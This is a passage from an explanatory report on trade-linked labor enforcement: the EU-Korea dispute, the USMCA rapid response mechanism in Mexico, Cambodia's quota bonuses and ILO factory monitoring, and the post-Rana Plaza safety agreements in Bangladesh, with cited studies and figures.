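But Korea's legislature had already amended the union law at the end of 2020, and the government complained that the panel had not taken this into account, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expert Panel*. Korea then ratified three ILO conventions, one on forced labor and two on union rights, as the European Economic and Social Committee reports. It did not ratify a fourth, on the abolition of forced labor.

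The EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said in a statement republished by EU Reporter that the panel process had led to concrete action. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* also treats the ratifications and the new union law as results of the case. The timing supports this view, since Korea's government proposed the ratification bills in 2019, after consultations had begun. But Korea had promised to reform its labor law when it joined the OECD in 1996, and an ILO committee had considered 13 cases against it over a quarter of a century. Karen Curtis, an ILO official, said several factors had created the momentum for ratification. The dispute probably hastened a change that others had been seeking for years.

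Nissen argues that the EU asked for too little. It dropped its complaints about collective bargaining and strikes after the consultations, despite little evidence that Korea had dealt with them. It also avoided mentioning the export industries, where Korea's big conglomerates had the most to lose.

Korea's response does not show that penalties are unnecessary. The EU wanted Korea's legislature to pass bills that the government itself had proposed. The United States wanted Guatemala's courts and inspectors to change how they did their daily work, despite resistance from employers, which would have been harder even for a willing government.

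The ruling also revived the objection from Singapore. If a labor chapter needs no link to trade, a large importer can use it to challenge another country's labor laws in general, and some commentators accused the panel of acting as an enforcer for the ILO. The panel answered that the two sides had agreed on a common floor, not identical laws. That answer is convincing for Korea, a rich country that had signed a clear promise, but less so for a poor country that accepts the same words because it depends on the importer's market.

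### From the country to the factory

The United States lost its case against Guatemala just as it was about to renegotiate NAFTA. The new treaty, the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), took effect in July 2020. Its negotiators reversed the burden of proof on the point that had decided the Guatemalan case. A failure to enforce labor laws is now presumed to affect trade or investment unless the accused government shows otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) traces this and other changes to the loss.

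Democrats in Congress wanted more than a better version of the old procedure, and President Trump needed their votes because they had won the House of Representatives in November 2018. In December 2019 they secured the rapid response mechanism, which lets a government act against a single workplace in the other country. Bown and Claussen (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, describe the mechanism as the main reason for the treaty's broad support. The House approved the treaty by 385 votes to 41, and the AFL-CIO endorsed it.

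The rapid response mechanism was aimed mainly at "protection contracts", agreements that many Mexican employers had signed with unions their workers had not chosen and sometimes did not know about. These contracts kept wages low and blocked independent unions. Mexico changed its constitution in 2017 and its labor law in 2019 to give workers a secret vote on their unions and contracts. Every existing contract had to go to a vote by May 2023. The old unions had strong reasons to interfere with those votes, and workers could complain through the mechanism when the unions did.

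The USMCA's rapid response mechanism applies to a plant in manufacturing, services or mining that exports to the other country or competes with its goods. Because this test establishes the link to trade before anyone examines a violation, a worker in a covered plant doesn't have to show that a dismissal gave the company an advantage. In its case against Guatemala, the United States had wanted the panel to read "affecting trade" in nearly the same way, as a description of which workplaces the rule covered.

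Brookings (2026) published an assessment by Mark Anner that sets out the procedure and its deadlines. With some details from Bown and Claussen, it works like this:

1. Anyone can send a petition to a committee led by the US Department of Labor and the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy. The committee has 30 days to decide whether the plant is covered and the evidence is credible. Officials can also open a case themselves, for example after a call to an anonymous hotline.
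2. If the committee accepts the petition, the United States asks Mexico to review the plant. It can also suspend the final settlement of import duties on the plant's goods.
3. Mexico's labor ministry investigates. If it finds that workers were denied their rights, Mexico has 45 days from the American request to try to put this right.
4. The two governments consult for 10 days on a repair plan. Such plans have included new union votes and outside observers.
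5. If the governments disagree, they can take the case to a panel of independent labor experts.
6. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can charge the ordinary tariff on the plant's goods or impose other penalties. After repeated violations it can refuse the goods entry. It must lift its sanctions as soon as the two governments agree that the problem is solved.

The suspended duties put pressure on the company before anyone has ruled against it. General Motors made pickup trucks in Silao, in central Mexico, and the ordinary American tariff on such trucks was 25 percent. On a truck valued at $40,000, the importer would not know for months whether it owed nothing or $10,000. As in the trade preference reviews that Suttner studied, the uncertainty alone can deter importers. Those reviews hurt exporters across a country, but this threat affects only one company, which can usually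 end it by letting its workers vote.

### What happened at the plants

The United States made its first request, in May 2021, about the Silao plant. The plant's union belonged to the Confederation of Mexican Workers (CTM), the largest of the old federations close to the state. After the two governments stepped in, more than 5,000 workers voted, and an independent union won in February 2022. Three months later it negotiated an 8.5 percent raise, followed by another 10 percent in March 2023. Inflation was 7.8 percent in 2022, so the first raise did little more than keep up with prices.

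Bown and Claussen followed the first three years of cases, most of them at suppliers to the car industry. These are some of the results:

| Plant | Votes cast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Silao | 5,478 | New union; raises of 8.5 and 10 percent |
| Panasonic, Reynosa | 1,590 | New union; raises of 9.5 and 11.9 percent, and back pay for workers who had protested |
| Tridonex, Matamoros | 1,302 | New union won the vote, but the old one's appeal let it keep the contract for another year |
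| Teksid Hierro, Frontera | 816 | New union; raise of 9 percent |
| VU Manufacturing, Piedras Negras | 287 | New union won the vote but never got a contract; the plant closed |

VU Manufacturing made armrests and door upholstery for cars. Workers there chose an independent union in August 2022, a month after the first case began. By December the union was accusing the company of bargaining in bad faith, and it filed a second petition. The two governments agreed on a remediation plan in March 2023. In October the company announced it would close the factory.

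The closure points to a risk of facility-level enforcement. A company may close a plant rather than comply, and its workers then lose more than they could have gained from a contract. But the closure is weak evidence that the mechanism generally drives production away. Anner reports that VU Manufacturing was already facing bankruptcy before the petition. General Motors and Panasonic, by contrast, stayed and raised pay.

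Governments have usually settled cases without a panel, and only six of about 40 American cases went to one. The first panel case concerned the San Martín mine in Zacatecas, where the United States accused Grupo México of operating during a strike and bargaining with an organization that had no right to represent the workers. In 2024 the panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the dispute had begun long before the agreement existed. Companies may therefore be able to escape the mechanism if their violations began before the agreement. For newer violations, most of the pressure has come from the steps before a panel.

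### How many workers gained?

By August 2025, the two governments had concluded 32 cases. In 11 of them, workers gained a new union, a new or revised contract, or both. In the car industry, unions had used the mechanism in 19 cases by September 2024 and won eight major contracts covering 21,348 workers. Wages under those contracts rose an average of 8.5 percent while annual inflation was 5.5 percent, a real gain of almost 3 percent.

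The US Trade Representative estimated in January 2025 that 42,000 workers had benefited from back pay, reinstatement or free union elections. That number is equivalent to less than 1 percent of Mexico's manufacturing workforce of more than five million. Congress set aside $180 million to support Mexico's labor reforms and $30 million to monitor compliance, a total of $5,000 for each of the 42,000 workers. But much of that money paid for training, inspection and new institutions that other workers can also use.

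Cases may also help workers at plants that never face one. A car company that saw what happened in Silao might hold a fair vote to avoid the same trouble. Anner thinks this helps explain why an independent union succeeded at a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí without filing a petition. He also says such effects have been too small to show up in Mexican wages generally.

Even the gains at individual plants are hard to attribute to American pressure. Mexico's new law would have led to some independent unions without it, and the old unions might also have negotiated raises in years of high inflation. A proper estimate would compare workers at plants that faced cases with similar workers at plants that did not. Bown and Claussen called for that kind of research in 2024. Wage figures from successful plants can't replace it because they leave out the plants where workers lost.

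The AFL-CIO endorsed the treaty but criticizes it harshly in *Unfulfilled promises*, a Brookings commentary (2026). It complains that workers in Mexico's export factories still earn about a tenth of what their American counterparts do, that companies keep moving jobs to Mexico, and that the American trade deficit with Mexico grew from $101 billion in 2021 to $171.5 billion in 2024. It praises the rapid response mechanism, but says that some cases have dragged on and that employers still blacklist union supporters and avoid serious bargaining.

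The trade deficit is a poor measure of whether a labor rule works, since it depends on saving, investment and many other things. The wage gap is a fairer complaint, because many supporters hoped stronger unions would narrow it. But the mechanism has reached so few workers that it could hardly have changed wages across the country, even if it had worked perfectly.

A bigger problem is that most unionized workers in Mexico still have the old unions. By the deadline in May 2023, workers had voted to approve 17,098 of an estimated 139,000 contracts. The approved contracts covered about 87 percent of union members. Yet Anner finds that undemocratic unions have manipulated the new system and kept control of most unionized workplaces. The agency that oversees union votes cannot fine employers, and the Mexican government has cut funding for the new labor institutions. Outside pressure can correct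 rigged votes only one at a time, so Mexico, with its thousands of contracts, needs its own inspectors and courts.

The mechanism also excludes farm workers, and in practice it applies only to Mexico. Although it is formally reciprocal between Mexico and the United States, Mexico can bring a claim against an American plant only if the plant is already under an enforced order from the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that handles union disputes. Mexico has never used it. Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico but none with the United States. This imbalance weakens the case for calling the mechanism a common standard, since an American worker dismissed for organizing can't use it to put pressure on an employer. Mexican critics can also fairly make a version of the complaint that poorer countries made in Singapore.

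### After the refusal to renew

The USMCA will expire in July 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it. In July 2026, at the first formal review, Mexico and Canada supported a 16-year extension, but the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form. The treaty and its rapid response mechanism remain in force. The three governments will now review the treaty every year until they renew it or it expires, and American and Mexican officials were still discussing labor issues that summer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

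The refusal gives the United States a chance to demand changes. The AFL-CIO had opposed renewal without them and wants deadlines for Mexico to enforce its labor law, with guaranteed funding for the new institutions. Others want the mechanism to cover farms and more American workplaces. Mexico, by contrast, has been asking for more evidence in each case and for the United States to use the mechanism only as a last resort. The second Trump administration has cut money for groups that help workers bring cases, although the Department of Labor announced $23 million for labor law enforcement in Mexico in 2026.

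American tariffs now also affect how much a plant risks by keeping its old union. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on cars and car parts from all countries, with exemptions for some goods that meet the USMCA's rules. Tariff-free access is now worth more to a plant that makes exempt goods, which makes the threat of losing it stronger. But some other tariffs, including those on steel and aluminum, apply to Mexican goods despite the USMCA, so a factory that already pays them has less to lose.

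## Can export quotas buy factory compliance, and what happened when they ended in 2005?

Mexican factories can lose tariff-free access to the United States for keeping workers out of independent unions. From 1999 to 2004, the United States instead rewarded Cambodia if working conditions in its clothing factories improved, by letting it sell more clothes to the United States the following year. The United States could offer this reward only because it already limited clothing imports from most poor countries.

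The limits on textile exports began in 1955, when the United States got Japan to restrain its shipments. *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA)* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) describes how they spread to other countries and fibers until governments combined them in the Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974. Under it, rich countries set a separate quota for each exporting country and type of product, such as cotton trousers. In 1994, governments agreed to remove all these quotas in four stages by January 1, 2005, but importing countries could choose which products to free first. The United States began with goods such as tents and life jackets, on which it had no quotas. It kept quotas until the final day on products that made up 49 percent of its 1990 import volume.

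### What a quota was worth

A quota makes a product scarce, which raises its price. Suppose a shirt sells for $5 in the United States, and a Chinese factory can make it for $3, including a normal profit. The factory would like to sell more shirts, but it needs an export license for each one and cannot get enough licenses. Each license is therefore worth $2 in extra profit to whoever holds it. The quota has the same effect as a 67 percent tax on a $3 shirt. Brambilla and colleagues cite an estimate by Francois and Woerz that American quotas acted like a 67 percent tax on Chinese clothing in 2002, compared with 5 percent on Indian clothing.

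A Cambodian factory that spends $4 making the same shirt can still sell it for $5, because its Chinese rival has run out of licenses. The quotas thus protected American manufacturers and also shielded less efficient exporters from Chinese competition. They also spread production across many poor countries, since a buyer that had used up one country's quota took its orders to another. Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, explains that Cambodia's clothing industry grew partly because its exports faced no quotas at first, which attracted buyers who faced limits elsewhere. Its clothing exports rose from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998.

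A larger quota can pay for better conditions. Suppose the Cambodian factory has a quota of 100,000 shirts and makes an extra $1 on each. A 9 percent bonus lets it sell 9,000 more shirts, for $9,000 in extra profit. If better conditions cost $6,000 a year, the factory gains $3,000. With a 4 percent bonus, it would lose $2,000.

But Cambodia's bonus depended on the whole country's performance. If there were 100 such factories and the bonus rose in proportion to the share that complied, up to 9 percent, each additional factory that complied would add 90 shirts to every factory's quota. It would spend $6,000 and get back $90, although the industry as a whole would gain $9,000. The factories would be in the same trap as the countries in the two-country game. They would also have a reason to police one another, because each would lose $90 whenever another failed to comply.

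### The bargain with Cambodia

By 1998, American textile companies wanted limits on clothing imports from Cambodia, and American labor groups had asked their government to review abuses in Cambodian factories. The United States and Cambodia signed an agreement in January 1999 that addressed both demands. It set quotas on the 12 largest categories of clothing and offered to raise them each year if factories substantially complied with Cambodian labor law and basic labor rights. The yearly increase could initially reach 14 percent, according to *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries* (Robertson, 2020).

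American and Cambodian officials met twice a year to agree on goals for the following months. Some goals concerned serious problems at particular factories, and others filled gaps in the law, such as how a union could prove that it represented a factory's workers. The talks also helped create an arbitration council, which heard 28 cases in its first ten months and resolved 85 percent of them. The United States awarded a quota bonus of 9 percent for each year from 2000 to 2002, then 12 percent for 2003 and 18 percent for 2004.

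Polaski thinks this worked better than threatening to withdraw trade preferences, because factories had to improve further to earn each bonus. Refusing a bonus is also easier than taking away access that exporters already have, since it does not disrupt existing orders. But Polaski was not a neutral observer, having led the American delegation at some of the meetings. The United States also decided the first two bonuses before it had any inspection results, so they cannot have rewarded measured improvements.

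### Who inspected, and what they published

Neither government wanted to rely on Cambodia's own labor inspectors, who often took bribes. Civil servants earned about $28 a month on average, while the minimum wage in the clothing factories was $45. The governments turned to the ILO, which had never inspected private workplaces. Its program, later called Better Factories Cambodia, began in 2001 with eight local monitors and a checklist of 156 items. The monitors came unannounced in teams of at least two, and the same team rarely visited a factory twice.

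At first, a factory could stay out of the program and still share in the national bonus. From March 2001, the Cambodian government gave quota for exports to the United States only to factories that joined, and nearly all exporters did.

Factories that had joined could still ignore what the monitors told them, so the ILO used publicity to put pressure on them. Its first report on a group of factories gave only combined results. After the monitors returned several months later, the ILO published each factory's name with a list of what it had and had not fixed. This let buyers compare every exporting factory in the country. Nike had started to leave Cambodia in 2000, after the BBC interviewed two apparently underage workers at one of its suppliers, and returned in 2002 once the ILO had begun reporting.

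Monitoring was cheap, costing about $3.46 per worker per year in its first three years. The two governments and the Cambodian manufacturers' association paid this cost, while the foreign buyers, whose reputations the monitoring protected, contributed nothing.

Polaski counted what had changed at the first 121 factories that the monitors revisited:

| Subject | Factories in full compliance | Factories that fixed some problems | Factories that fixed none |
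|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 35 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 52 | 26 | 43 |
| Safety and health | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Freedom of association | 24 | 67 | 30 |

Almost every factory made some safety repairs, though none made all of them. Excessive hours were harder to change, perhaps because a factory that cuts overtime may miss its deadlines. Nearly all exporters belonged to the program, so these results have no comparison group, and some factories might have improved without the program.

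Jobs in Cambodia's garment industry grew from about 80,000 in 1998 to 220,000 at the end of 2004. Polaski argues that good conditions attracted buyers even where they earned no quota bonus. From 1999 to 2002, Cambodia's exports to the United States grew by 302 percent for garments without quotas, but by only 45 percent for garments with them. This is weak evidence, because quotas are meant to limit growth, so factories had reason to expand in garments without them whatever buyers thought of working conditions.

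### Does naming factories make them comply?

The ILO stopped naming factories in November 2006, under pressure from the factories. Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, used this change to test whether publicity had mattered. They had records of 1,154 inspections at 363 factories between 2001 and 2008, covering about 405 questions.

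Average compliance was higher after the ILO stopped naming factories, partly because factories kept most of their earlier improvements and new ones started from a higher level. Ang and colleagues therefore looked at how often factories met a requirement for the first time. Factories were about 25 percentage points more likely to do so while the ILO was naming them, or 45 points when the researchers compared each factory only with itself. After 2006, progress slowed in factories that supplied brands publicly committed to social responsibility. In factories without such a buyer, average compliance fell but stayed above its starting level.

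The quota bonus had ended almost two years earlier, so its end does not easily explain the change. But publicity stopped for all factories at once, so anything else that changed at about the same time could have affected the result. When Ang and colleagues used only data from the year around the end of publicity, they still found a large effect at second inspections but none at third ones.

The ILO resumed naming factories in 2013 and put the first results online in March 2014. This time it published every factory's record on 21 issues, including child labor, locked emergency exits and minimum pay, and a longer list of issues for the factories with the worst scores. *Lights On* (Robertson 2019) compares the 21 issues with those the ILO did not publish for every factory, and finds that compliance on the 21 rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the others.

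That is a better comparison than the one available in 2006, but the gain in compliance is small. Some of it may have come at the expense of the other issues, if managers moved money and attention to the published ones. In the factories with the worst scores, compliance fell by 3.6 points relative to the rest. Many of these factories were small, and Robertson suggests that they lacked the money and buyers they needed to improve, which publicity could not provide.

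### Did better conditions close factories?

Clothing factories often close, and having to spend more on working conditions might make them close sooner. Robertson, Brown and Dehejia (2016), in *Working Conditions and Factory Survival*, followed 446 Cambodian factories from 2001 to 2010, about 41 percent of which closed. They found little evidence that better conditions made closure more likely. Factories that improved pay practices, communication or personnel management between their first two inspections were more likely to survive.

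This does not prove that the improvements kept them open. The result was sensitive to whether the analysis included the number of unions, and an owner who expects to close has little reason to invest in better conditions. In *Is there an Efficiency Case for International Labor Standards?*, Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2013) did reject the possibility that compliance and survival both simply depended on a factory's type of buyer and access to credit.

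Factories also did not seem to cut wages to pay for better conditions. Warren and Robertson (2011) found in *Globalization, Wages, and Working Conditions* that Cambodian factories with better conditions tended to pay more. In Im and McLaren's model of trade, by contrast, employers offer better conditions so that they can pay less.

### What happened when the quotas ended

The United States had restricted China more tightly than almost any other exporter. Its quotas covered 61 percent of the product groups that China sold it, compared with 20 percent for Bangladesh and 17 percent for Cambodia. China also had to wait until it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 to benefit from the earlier stages of the phaseout. When the last quotas ended on January 1, 2005, its exports surged. Brambilla and colleagues measured how the quantity of newly freed textiles and clothes that each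 region sold to the United States changed that year:

| Exporter | Change in 2005 |
|---|---|
| China | +271 percent |
| South Asia | +20 percent |
| Southeast Asia | No change |
| North America (outside the US) | −14 percent |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −16 percent |
| East Asia (without China) | −24 percent |

These figures are for goods rather than jobs, but sewing jobs generally rise and fall with orders. Sub-Saharan Africa's loss was especially abrupt because its exports had been growing strongly for several years.

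*Testing the theory of trade policy*, an analysis of American imports, found that prices of Chinese goods that had faced tight quotas also fell in 2005, by 38 percent. Prices of goods without tight quotas hardly changed, so a general fall in costs probably doesn't explain the drop. Some of it came from lower quality, because exporters no longer had to save scarce licenses for more expensive clothes. A 38 percent fall would cut the price of the Chinese shirt in the earlier example from $5 to $3.10. A Cambodian factory that needs $4 a shirt would then have no extra profit, and permission to sell 9 percent more shirts would be worth nothing to it.

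The same study estimated that the quotas had cost American consumers $63 per household per year. Shoppers were paying for the scarcity that made Cambodia's bonus valuable, although the bonus had seemed almost free because it took no money from the American budget.

American manufacturers soon persuaded their government to restrict China again, using a temporary safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the World Trade Organization. The new limits, which covered 22 product groups and lasted until the end of 2008, were generous. China's quota for cotton trousers had been 2.4 million dozen in 2004. It sold 18.4 million dozen in 2005, and the new limit for 2006 was 19.7 million dozen. The safeguards slowed the growth of China's exports but did little to return orders to the countries that had lost them.

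### Did orders go to the lowest standards?

China's export surge after 2005 mainly reflected how much the quotas had held it back, rather than a race to the bottom. Exports of an earlier group of Chinese goods had also roughly quadrupled when the United States removed its quotas on them in 2002. China did not have to lower its labor standards to win the orders in either case.

Wages alone do not explain where orders went after the quotas ended in 2005. South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, where wages were relatively high, lost business and low-wage South Asia gained it, but sub-Saharan Africa lost business despite its low wages. A factory also has to deliver large orders on time, and a productive one can pay more per worker and still charge less per shirt. China had an advantage in these respects. It also barred independent unions, which may have helped keep its costs down, and trade figures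 cannot separate that effect from its other advantages.

Buyers said they also cared about working conditions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Promoting Cambodia's Competitiveness in Post-MFA World* (2005), a summary of a meeting held that July, reports that buyers considered labor compliance along with price and time to market, and did not want to buy everything from China. In World Bank surveys that Polaski cites, buyers rated Cambodia's labor standards above those of its regional competitors and planned to keep ordering if the ILO kept monitoring.

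Cambodia's exports to the United States kept growing after 2005, which is more convincing evidence than what buyers say in a survey. Robertson argues that exports should have fallen if compliance had raised costs and factories had complied only to earn the bonus. That may be right, but he also points out that China and Vietnam, two of Cambodia's main competitors, still faced limits for several years. The growth shows that monitored factories could compete with China while its exports were partly restricted, which is much easier than competing without those restrictions.

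### What lasted in Cambodia

Compliance did not collapse when the bonus ended. In Robertson's data, the average factory met 83 percent of the requirements in 2006, 94 percent in 2010 and 89 percent in 2017. Most of the increase came between 2006 and 2007, when the average rose by ten points. Changes in the inspection system may account for part of that rise, so the slower decline after 2010 is probably a better guide to conditions in the factories. Other research that Robertson reviews found that individual factories seldom reversed an improvement once they had made it.

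The checklist could not capture some of the worst problems, and the monitors could not correct others. In 2013 the program found that 90 percent of newly registered factories had all their workers on short-term contracts. If a worker joined a union or became pregnant, managers could get rid of her by not renewing her contract. About 2,400 workers fainted on the job in 2011, and investigators suspected a mixture of poor nutrition, bad ventilation, chemicals and long hours.

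The scores were least informative about unions. In one study, factories met 97.5 percent of the requirements on strikes, but the checklist covered only what employers did. The government used force against protesting garment workers in early 2014, and a year later union officials said it was still blocking most independent unions from registering. Exporters also faced tariffs despite good factory scores when the European Union punished the government for political repression in 2020.

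The program covered only factories that exported, so work could also move out of its reach. These factories often passed work to smaller workshops that the monitors did not visit. Workers there were more likely to have casual jobs and found it harder to join a union. Nobody has measured how much work moved because of the inspections rather than the ordinary pressure to cut costs.

Polaski expected a Cambodian agency to take over the monitoring in 2009. In 2020, Robertson still described it as an international program, which visited exporting factories about every eight months and got most of its money from user fees. It also trained managers and workers, because audits alone had not solved enough problems. To punish factories, the program relied on the government, which could refuse them permission to export, and on buyers, who could move their orders.

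The ILO and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, have copied the program elsewhere under the name Better Work. By 2019 Better Work operated in Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, Haiti, Indonesia, Jordan, Nicaragua and Vietnam. Vietnam's program announced in 2015 that it would name factories and publish their records on critical issues, according to *Public Disclosure in Vietnam*. Jordan's program has also published its inspection results.

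Robertson cites research by Kotikula and colleagues that linked participation in Better Work to higher exports. This gives no sign that buyers avoid monitored factories, but the program may have gone to countries whose exports were already growing. In several of these countries joining is voluntary, so factories with the worst conditions can stay out, as Cambodian factories could until March 2001.

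## Did the agreements signed after the Rana Plaza collapse make factories safer?

Cambodia's monitors could publish a factory's faults, but each buyer decided for itself whether to respond. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh, more than 200 buyers signed a contract with unions, promising to have their suppliers inspected and to stop ordering from any that refused to make repairs.

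### April 24, 2013

The day before the collapse, a municipal engineer inspected cracks in Rana Plaza, an eight-story commercial building outside Dhaka. He judged it unsafe and recommended evacuation. The shops, a bank branch and five garment factories closed that afternoon, but the garment workers had to return the next morning or lose their jobs. At least 1,133 people died in the collapse. Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman (2019), in *Multi–stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza*, ask why the garment workers went back when the building's other workers did not. Fewer than one in ten garment factories had a union, so part of the answer is probably that few workers could refuse.

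Many large buyers already inspected their suppliers against private codes, but these inspections largely overlooked the most serious safety risks. Rana Plaza's structure was unsuitable for heavy machinery, which an inspector could not learn by checking pay records or fire extinguishers. Bangladesh's government enforced its labor laws weakly, and about a tenth of the members of parliament had a direct business interest in the clothing industry.

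### Two agreements

European brands and unions created the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013. Boudreau explains in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* that several American retailers refused to sign because unions were parties to it and it subjected buyers to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its members included Walmart and Gap, whose executives had said two years earlier that paying for safety repairs was unfeasible.

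| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | More than 200, mostly European | 29, mostly American |
| Unions | Two global federations and eight Bangladeshi ones signed | Limited role |
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding |
| Arbitration | Binding, with awards enforceable in national courts | No binding arbitration |
| Findings | Published for each factory | Published for each factory |
| Cost of repairs | Factories paid, but buyers had to ensure that enough money was available | Factories paid |
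| Factories that refused repairs | Lost the right to supply any signatory | Lost the right to supply any member |
| Buyers' minimum commitment | Five years, with some duty to keep up orders for the first two | Two years |

Buyers paid for the inspections under both agreements. Engineers checked each factory's wiring, fire protection and structure against Bangladesh's building code, then set deadlines for repairs. By April 2018 the Accord had inspected 2,022 factories and the Alliance 836. About half of the Alliance's factories also supplied Accord brands.

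### Why buyers had more power together

A buyer enforcing its own code can threaten to withdraw only its own orders, which may not be enough to make a factory owner pay for repairs. Suppose a factory earns $50,000 a year from each of ten brands and needs $200,000 in repairs. If one brand threatens to leave, the owner risks losing $50,000 a year and may prefer to look for another customer. If seven brands threaten to leave together, the owner risks losing $350,000 a year, and keeping that income would cover the repairs in about seven months.

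A joint agreement also protects a brand from being undercut by its main rivals if they sign too, because they then face similar safety costs.

A brand may promise to drop unsafe suppliers and then keep one because it is cheap or an order is late. Under the Accord, unions could take that brand to arbitration. The Alliance had no such clause but still suspended 179 factories, so buyers can put heavy pressure on factories without a binding contract. The Accord's legal force probably mattered more for promises that cost buyers money, such as keeping up orders or helping with repairs.

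### Repairs and deaths

The Accord's program continues under a successor agreement. By September 30, 2026, it covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Inspectors had recorded 297,126 safety problems since 2013, and factories had completed an average of 81 percent of their required repairs.

A factory can replace all its wiring, reach 81 percent and still lack proper fire doors, so that average does not show how much danger remains. An April statement that appears alongside the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of factories have not finished their repairs. Some of these may have joined recently, but others have had years to comply.

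Before the agreements, fatal factory fires were common. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, cites fire service figures showing that 213 fires killed 414 garment workers from 2006 to 2009. In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than a hundred people. Bangladesh has had no garment factory disaster on the scale of Tazreen or Rana Plaza since the agreements began, and they are plausibly part of the reason.

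The number of lives the agreements saved is much harder to estimate. Boudreau counts at least 128 deaths in the industry in the year before Rana Plaza, most of them in the Tazreen fire. Because one disaster can cause nearly all of a year's deaths, several years with few deaths may partly be luck. The government was also inspecting factories during this period, and no similar group of large exporters stayed outside the agreements for comparison.

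Workers' reports support the case that factories became safer. LSE researchers Sarah Ashwin, Naila Kabeer and Rachel Alexander interviewed 152 factory managers and surveyed 1,500 garment workers at home, where managers could not listen. In factories under either agreement, 96 percent of workers said they felt safe, though this is weak evidence about the buildings' structure. Stronger evidence of improvement is that 90 percent said they could refuse to enter a building that seemed unsafe, which the workers at Rana Plaza could not do.

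### A trial of safety committees

Boudreau tested one part of the Alliance's work with a randomized trial. Since 2013, Bangladeshi law has required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted because they feared the committees would be a step toward collective bargaining, and few factories complied. Of 1,549 government-supervised factories, only 210 had formed committees by mid-2017, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials.

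The Alliance had to introduce its committee program in stages, so it let Boudreau choose at random which factories went first. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained committee members for two days and then monitored the committees closely for six months, while the other 43 waited to start the program. The monitored committees had to meet, assess risks and send proof of each task, and a factory that repeatedly failed to do so could lose its Alliance customers.

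After about five months, the treated factories scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on compliance with the committee law and 0.16 higher on an index of safety conditions and awareness. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.16 standard deviations would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to ahead of 56 percent of factories. In the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 percent. Recorded minor injuries rose slightly, probably because workers became more willing to report them.

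Wages and employment did not fall, and Boudreau could rule out all but a small loss of productivity. The safety gains came mainly from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Ten months after the first visit, the treated factories still scored higher on safety, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

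All 84 factories were already subject to the Alliance's building inspections, so the trial measures what stronger committees add to a program of inspections and repairs, not what the program achieved by itself. The trial was also too small to detect an effect on deaths, and no deaths occurred in either group.

### Who paid for the repairs?

None of the 152 managers the LSE researchers interviewed reported any help from buyers with the cost of repairs. Managers also said that buyers were paying less for clothes. One complained that buyers would neither lend him money nor guarantee him orders. Small and medium-sized companies found the costs hardest to bear.

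Ineke Zeldenrust of the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist group that signed the Accord as a witness, questioned this finding. She said that factories and brands had confirmed 1,645 written plans for financing repairs by October 2018, and that factories had made only 127 requests for help. In most plans, the factory had agreed to pay for everything itself. Alexander answered that some owners had not wanted to damage their relationship with buyers by officially reporting a lack of support.

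The two accounts can be reconciled. If 127 requests for financial help came from roughly 1,645 factories, only about a dozen of the 152 managers would have worked for a factory that asked. The Accord's legal force seems to have achieved least on financial help, because the brands that owed it were also the factories' customers, and a supplier who is afraid to ask for help gains little from a right to it.

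Factories may have recovered some of the cost by working more efficiently. *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?* (Ahsan and Iqbal, 2025) combines the agreements' repair records with trade data and a factory survey. Its preliminary results link safety compliance to more cost-saving and monitoring technology, but also to less improvement in clothing quality. The results also suggest that safe factories can attract large brands, and that owners underinvest in safety partly because they are unsure of the return.

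### Wages, hours and contracts

Workers may have borne part of the cost too. In a study summarized in a VoxEU column, Bossavie, Cho and Heath used six rounds of Bangladesh's labor force survey from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries, chosen because it had followed a similar path before 2013. This method, called a synthetic control, estimates what would have happened to garment workers without Rana Plaza and the reforms that followed.

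Working conditions, including benefits as well as health and safety, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. The effects on pay and job security were less favorable:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Up 20 percent in 2013, no change in 2015, down 25 percent in 2016 | Almost no change by 2016 |
| Weekly hours | Up 3.4 by 2016, after an initial fall | Up 3.7 on average |
| Chance of having a written contract | Down 19 percentage points by 2016 | Down 8.8 points on average, but not statistically significant |

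A summary of the full paper, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, puts the 2016 fall in women's wages at 20 percent. Bossavie, Cho and Heath could not say whether workers were better or worse off overall, because they did not know how much pay workers would give up for better conditions.

The estimates also reflect everything else that happened to the industry after April 2013. The government raised the minimum wage, which probably explains the early gain in women's pay, and buyers became warier of subcontractors. The survey covered garment workers generally, not only those in inspected factories. The estimates therefore do not show that the Accord lowered women's wages, although factories that had to pay for repairs while the prices they received fell had a reason to cut labor costs.

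### Where the orders went

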